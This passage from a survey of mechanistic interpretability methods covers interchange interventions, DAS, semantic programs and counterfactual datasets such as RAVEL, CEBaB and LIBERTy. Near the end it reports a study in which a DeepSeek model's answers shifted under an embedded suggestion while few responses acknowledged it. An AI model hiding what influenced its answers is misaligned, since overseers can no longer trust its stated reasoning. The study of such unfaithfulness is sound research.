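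The pattern in the remaining rows also makes sense, because a transformer reads from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. When the question asks who loves tea, the lexical mechanism can't work, so the model has to rely on the pointer.

Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found a similar mix of mechanisms. To get closer to natural text, they inserted filler sentences between the groups, such as "this is a known fact", chosen because they added nothing new to track. The pattern stayed much the same at first, even with ten times as many tokens. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. A real story would introduce more people and objects, and the three-part model might be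 incomplete there too.

### When several algorithms fit

An algorithm can also pass every test without being the only candidate. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps. Most of these are easy to dismiss, but serious alternatives are also common. For example, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first, and others look for duplicates.

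Interventions rule out only the rival causal models that predict a wrong output for some swap. In the "exclusive or" network that Méloux and colleagues studied, two arrangements of logic gates remained after the interventions.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would need to show why the problem would disappear at larger scale.

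Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics use different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Two such algorithms may be equally useful to someone who wants to change the continent the network assigns to Paris, but someone who wants to know whether the network derives the continent from the country has to choose between them.

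### What a failed prediction can teach

The best argument for writing out a causal model is that it can then be shown to be wrong. The positional explanation predicted one particular answer for every swap, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues could see that the wrong answers clustered around the predicted one. This suggested an approximate position instead of an exact one.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* later found the same weakness with less manual inspection. It applied its method for partitioning inputs to the position-only model on lists of ten groups. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The method separated questions about the first three groups and the last one from questions about the six in between. Using this rule to assign new inputs to the well-explained set gave an IIA of 90% on that set. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%, so list position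 did not capture everything that separated success from failure.

The defense works well for incomplete algorithms, as long as the failures have a pattern and somebody recognizes it. It also requires a causal model that could turn out to be wrong, unlike the trivial model of addition, whose only variable is the total.

Low scores are less informative when they combine different kinds of failure. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA answered wrongly after an edit to its weights. It still gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering (for example, with "unknown") in 45%, and produced another wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. An accuracy score counts all three as errors, although only the first is a sign that the edit had no effect on the question.

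The Isolate score has the same limitation. After an edit to the country, a wrong answer about the continent could be "Asia", which the dependent model predicts, or something unrelated such as "Africa". Reporting how many of the errors match the source city would at least show whether the dependent model is worth testing, and it could be done with the existing outputs.

Rival algorithms are a harder case. A researcher can choose between them if the two predict different results for some swap, but has to think of both algorithms first. If they predict the same result for every possible swap, the researcher needs other evidence, such as an account of what the rest of the network is doing.

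The defense doesn't help with examples that the filter removes or facts that nobody listed, because the causal model makes no predictions about them. Adding attributes narrows the gap. But with RAVEL's current list, an edit to Paris's country that also changed its river, mayor and population could get the same Isolate score as an edit that left them unchanged.

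## Experiments that do without a complete causal model

To use DAS, a researcher writes a whole algorithm, but the training and the score use only its output after a swap. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA doesn't depend on the algorithm's variables or intermediate steps. If two algorithms give the same output after every swap, an alignment has the same IIA with both. The researcher could therefore state the expected output directly instead of writing an algorithm.

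Muratore and Mathis built a method on this idea. The researcher writes a "semantic program", which consists of a list of the answers a variable can produce and a rule for which of them a swap should lead to. The expected answer comes from the unedited network.

### Listing answers instead of writing an algorithm

The example prompt is "Coconuts are brown. What color are coconuts?", followed by four colors labeled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option. The variable under test is the position of the correct option.

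A causal model of this task would have to find the option that fits the question, store its position and output the label at that position. The semantic program needs only the labels in the order of the options, "X, C, P, A", which researchers can write down without knowing which option is right or how the network finds it.

The researcher then runs the unedited network and notes the probability $p_i$ of each listed answer. Two quantities follow:

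$$Z=\sum_i p_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{p_i}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the total probability the network gives to the listed answers. Each $q_i$ is one answer's fraction of $Z$, and Muratore and Mathis call these fractions the reading. If "C" has a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels have 0.05 each, $Z$ is 0.85 and the reading is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06).

Suppose a source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. The simplest rule is that, after the swap, the network should favor the same option position on the base as it does on the source. If it favors the fourth option on the source, it should answer "A" on the base. An edit that only copied the source's answer letter would produce "D", which isn't one of the base's labels.

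The search for the subspace works as in DAS, except that the label is a set of probabilities instead of a single right answer. With $\tau$ for the expected reading and $\tilde q$ for the reading after the swap, the loss in most of the experiments is

$$-\sum_i\tau_i\log\tilde q_i.$$

This loss doesn't measure how much probability stays on the list. For arithmetic, where an answer takes several tokens, Muratore and Mathis added a term that keeps the probability on the list. They also paired base and source prompts at random instead of preparing pairs by hand.

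### An on/off gate for Cause and Isolate

For questions about cities, a swap should change some answers and leave others alone. The rule therefore includes a gate $\gamma$, which is either 1 or 0:

$$\tau=\gamma\,q(s)+(1-\gamma)\,q(b)$$

Here $q(s)$ and $q(b)$ are the readings for the source and the base. The gate is 1 if the base question is about the edited attribute. After a swap of Tokyo's continent into Paris, the expected reading for "Paris is in the continent of" is the network's reading for Tokyo's continent, which is the Cause requirement. For "People in Paris speak", the gate is 0 and the expected reading is the network's reading for Paris before the swap, which is the Isolate requirement.

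These labels include the network's own errors, so judging an edit no longer requires a table of facts. But the gate is still set as if attributes were independent. When the target is the country and the question is about the continent, Muratore and Mathis set the gate to 0, while a researcher who thinks the continent should change with the country could set it to 1. A person still has to choose this one bit for each pair of attributes.

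RAVEL also needs an extra question in the program. A source sentence about a football match doesn't prompt for any attribute of the city it mentions, so the researcher writes a separate question to measure the attribute in the unedited network.

### How it compares with DAS

On MIB's multiple-choice, science and addition tasks, the semantic programs matched or beat the published DAS scores in 10 of 12 comparisons at the best layer and trailed by about a point in the other two. The published DAS runs used fewer training steps and only the benchmark's prepared pairs, so Muratore and Mathis also ran a fairer test, with 768 training steps and 12,256 training examples for both methods. For the option-position variable at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 91.7% and the semantic program scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how its loss treated $Z$. The two methods performed about equally,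 but this test covered only one variable at one layer.

The same variable served for an experiment on what prepared pairs contribute. A dataset of such pairs supplies a label, a choice of which source goes with which base, and a pool of different sources. Muratore and Mathis varied these separately and got the following scores in percent:

| Sources | Label from the unedited network | Label from the causal model |
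|---|---|---|
| Prepared pairs | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Same sources, reshuffled among the bases | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Only the 108 base prompts, paired at random | 84.2 | – |
| All 383 usable prompts, paired at random | 90.8 | – |

Reshuffling the sources barely lowered the score with the network's own labels, while shrinking the pool of sources lowered it by more than five points. Most of the difference came from random pairing being able to draw on every available prompt. This may depend on the variable. With four positions, two random questions usually have different correct positions, but for an attribute that most entities share, random pairs would seldom require a change.

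These runs still contained correct answers, because they used only the 383 prompts that the network answered correctly. Training on all 440 prompts lowered the score by 0.9 points on Gemma and by 1.8 on a small Qwen model.

A further test changed the option labels without retraining the subspace. The edited network always chose the source's position when both questions had lowercase labels, and did so on 92% to 96% of pairs when the source had digits and the base had the original letters. When the source had letters and the base had digits, it did so on only 45% to 49% of pairs, even though the network answers 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly. The subspaces from DAS gave the same pattern. The position in the subspace evidently doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the network must also use something outside the subspace to answer questions with digits.

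### Science questions that the network gets wrong

The method is most useful for tasks where nobody can write the algorithm. For example, Muratore and Mathis used four-option science questions from ARC (Easy), a public question set. The labels are easy to list, but a causal model that computed the answers would have to encode the science.

The training set had 2,241 questions. Gemma-2 2B answers 79.7% of them correctly, and the set includes the ones it gets wrong. The experiment compared four kinds of label: the network's full reading, its top answer with its confidence in that answer, its top answer alone, and the correct answer. The test used 589 pairs of unfamiliar questions, and in 111 of these pairs the network answers the source question wrongly.

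The table shows how often the edited network gave the source's own answer, and the score under MIB's usual standard. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Training label | Source's answer, all pairs | Source's answer, source wrong | MIB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 94.8 | 85.9 | 70.0 |
| Top answer and its confidence | 95.2 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Top answer only | 92.9 | 79.3 | 68.3 |
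| Correct answer | 92.4 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| No edit | 25.6 | 30.6 | – |

When the network answered the source question incorrectly, the edit carried over that wrong answer 85.9% of the time after training on readings and 72.1% after training on correct answers. Muratore and Mathis argue that the correct label for such a question describes the task rather than the network's state, which is what a swap tests. Training on correct answers searches for a subspace that turns the network's mistake into the correct answer, and the source activation may not contain one.

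Each standard gave the higher score to the labels that resembled it, so we can't tell from the scores alone which standard is right. The correct-answer version's lead on MIB's score is also about as large as the variation between runs. But for someone who wants to know what the network represents, the network's own answer is the better label, because a successful swap should transfer that answer.

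The program for these questions has no gate. Every question is about the same variable, so the 85.9% figure is comparable to a Cause score, and the test has no equivalent of an Isolate score.

### Why RAVEL was harder

On MIB's version of RAVEL, which does use the gate, the semantic programs trailed DAS for every attribute. These are the best-layer scores in percent:

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
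|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Semantic program | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |

Muratore and Mathis attribute the gap to the network's readings. The list for RAVEL contains the first tokens of every country, continent and language in the data, and the network often spreads its probability over many of them. For the continent, the top entry was the right value on only 43.8% of prompts. Errors in these readings carry over into labels taken from the network, while MIB's test counts the correct fact as the right answer.

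Swapping a random subspace probably changes few answers, yet it scored 62% for the continent, the same as swapping the whole activation had reached at its best layer. This fits the explanation that about a quarter of the test pairs share a continent. DAS's lead for the continent in Gemma shrinks from 35 points to 23 when measured from 62% instead of 50%.

### People rewriting restaurant reviews

A semantic program needs a short list of possible answers. An older approach gets the counterfactual by editing the text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

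The dataset grew from 2,299 real reviews to 15,089 texts. Five other workers labeled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated each whole text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases.

To find the effect of the food on a network that predicts star ratings, one runs it on both versions and subtracts:

$$\text{effect}=\mathcal N(x_{\text{edited}})-\mathcal N(x_{\text{original}})$$

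A person writes the text, but the experiment measures the effect on the network's predictions, which can differ from the effect on human ratings. Changing the service from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars on average and BERT's predictions by 1.42, so an accurate explanation of BERT should give 1.42. Abraham and colleagues used such effects to grade explanation methods, and most did worse than simply finding another review with the desired combination of aspects.

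*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) then used the edited reviews as labels for interchange interventions. Suppose the base review praises the food and the source is any review that complains about it. Swapping the source's values into the part reserved for food should make the output match what the original network predicts for the human-edited base review. For BERT, this reduced one measure of error in the predicted effects from 0.74, the best earlier result, to 0.45.

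But the swap took place in a new network, trained to imitate the original and to keep each aspect in its assigned place. The swap's success shows that a network can be trained to keep the aspects separate, whereas DAS looks for a separation in a network that already exists.

The star rating partially checks for side effects. If the source review also has worse service and the edit carries that over, the predicted rating will usually be too low. But two side effects in opposite directions could cancel out, and a single rating doesn't show which aspect changed.

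### Language models as the writers

Paying people to write counterfactual edits is expensive, and their edits are only guesses at what a restaurant reviewer would have written if the meal had been different. More recent studies use language models to write the edits. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), for example, measures a concept's influence by comparing a model's answers to original and counterfactual questions.

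Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, made the counterfactual precise by writing a causal model of the text's content. They did this for interviews with nurses, descriptions of symptoms, and job applications. The causal model first sets the facts, and GPT-4o then writes a text that contains them. In the interviews, a nurse's department depends on gender and race through the formula

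$$D=\mathrm{round}(0.5\,G+0.4\,R+0.4+\varepsilon),$$

with results below 0 or above 3 moved to the nearest limit. $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a number from 0 to 3 that stands for race, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Take a man with $R=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$. His result is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Changing only the gender and keeping the same noise gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. GPT-4o then rewrites the interview with both changes, following the same outline and the same invented background facts.

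The formula is artificial, and Toker and colleagues don't present it as a description of real hospitals, but it determines which other facts should change when one is edited.

Thirteen annotators checked the texts. On average, they found 94.2% of the intended facts, ranging from 84.7% in job applications to 100% in descriptions of symptoms. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 on average for how plausibly they read as the same person's text in a world with one fact changed.

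A plausible edit can still have the wrong consequences. Toker and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, edit the original texts, and used its edits to predict how strongly each fact affected a classifier. These predictions ranked pairs of effects correctly only 49% of the time, compared with 74% for the best method that searched for similar existing texts. On CEBaB, edits by language models had done better than such searches. *LIBERTy* attributes this to people and language models both changing as little as possible when they edit, so that CEBaB partly measured how well a model imitates a human editor.

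Language models also make changes they weren't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score other models' answers. They found that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos when it rewrote a text to be more positive or negative. They correct for this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites. For example, suppose a reward model adds two points for positive sentiment and one for having no typos. A negative text with typos scores 0, its positive rewrite scores 3, and a second rewrite, back to negative, scores 1. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 3, which includes the point for fixing typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives 2, the correct effect of sentiment.

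This works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect adds to that of the sentiment. Even then, it corrects only an average, so the label for a single swap would still include the effect of any unintended changes in that rewrite.

Small edits by hand can also mislead. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They also reanalyzed an earlier study of medical decisions against a baseline of paraphrases, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. This baseline doesn't erase every effect, since a clear gender bias remained in a task about guessing occupations. Anyone who takes labels from a rewritten prompt needs this control, because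 otherwise sensitivity to wording looks like an effect of the attribute.

### Labels for every word of a long answer

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) extended labels from the network to free text. They gave models descriptions of personal conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 responses found only 113 that openly acknowledged it.

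The experiment compares two prompts, one with the suggestion and one without, on the same written response. At each word, the model's probabilities for the next word differ between the prompts. A small added network learns to edit the activations under one prompt so that the probabilities match those under the other. Nobody has to list the possible answers or decide what the response should say, which is hard to do for an edit to a travel diary.

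They measure success by how much of the original difference the edit removes:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{difference with the edit}}{\text{difference without it}}$$

In the DeepSeek model, recovery was 47.8%, but only 20.4% when the added network was trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead of its output probabilities. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* similarly combines distribution matching with interchange interventions to steer a model's behavior.

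The added network computes a new edit for each activation, so it could produce the right output in a way the model never does, much like the flexible alignments that Sutter and colleagues warned about. Im and colleagues therefore use the network to form hypotheses, which they then test by patching the model's own activations.

Their labels also don't separate the target from everything else. If the suggestion makes the model harsher, more formal and less certain, a perfect edit reproduces all three changes, and we can't tell from the labels whether two of them are side effects.

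### What a person still has to specify

None of these approaches works without human choices:

| Approach | What a person specifies | Standard for Isolate |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL with MDAS | attributes, a table of facts, and which attributes are independent | the base entity's true values |
| Semantic program | possible answers, a transfer rule and a gate | the network's own answer for the base, if the program has a gate |
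| CEBaB | aspects and editing goals, and the edited texts themselves | annotators check the other aspects of the text, but the network gives only one rating |
| LIBERTy | a causal model of the text's content | facts that don't depend on the edited one stay the same, but only in the text |
| RATE | an attribute and an instruction for rewriting | none for a single edit; unintended changes cancel on average |
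| Matching free text | two versions of a prompt | none |

The semantic program comes closest to replacing RAVEL's labels, since it keeps both scores and drops the table of facts. For longer text, a researcher could combine approaches by putting "Imagine that Paris is in Japan" before the story about Claire and recording the network's probabilities for the next words. Those probabilities could serve as labels for a swap of the country, including for the river and the money in her purse.

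But a mismatch would be hard to interpret. If the swapped network still gave French as the language on the radio while the prompted one gave Japanese, the swap might have missed part of the network's representation of the country. The network might also handle a fact in its prompt differently from one it has stored, as Cohen and colleagues' results suggest.
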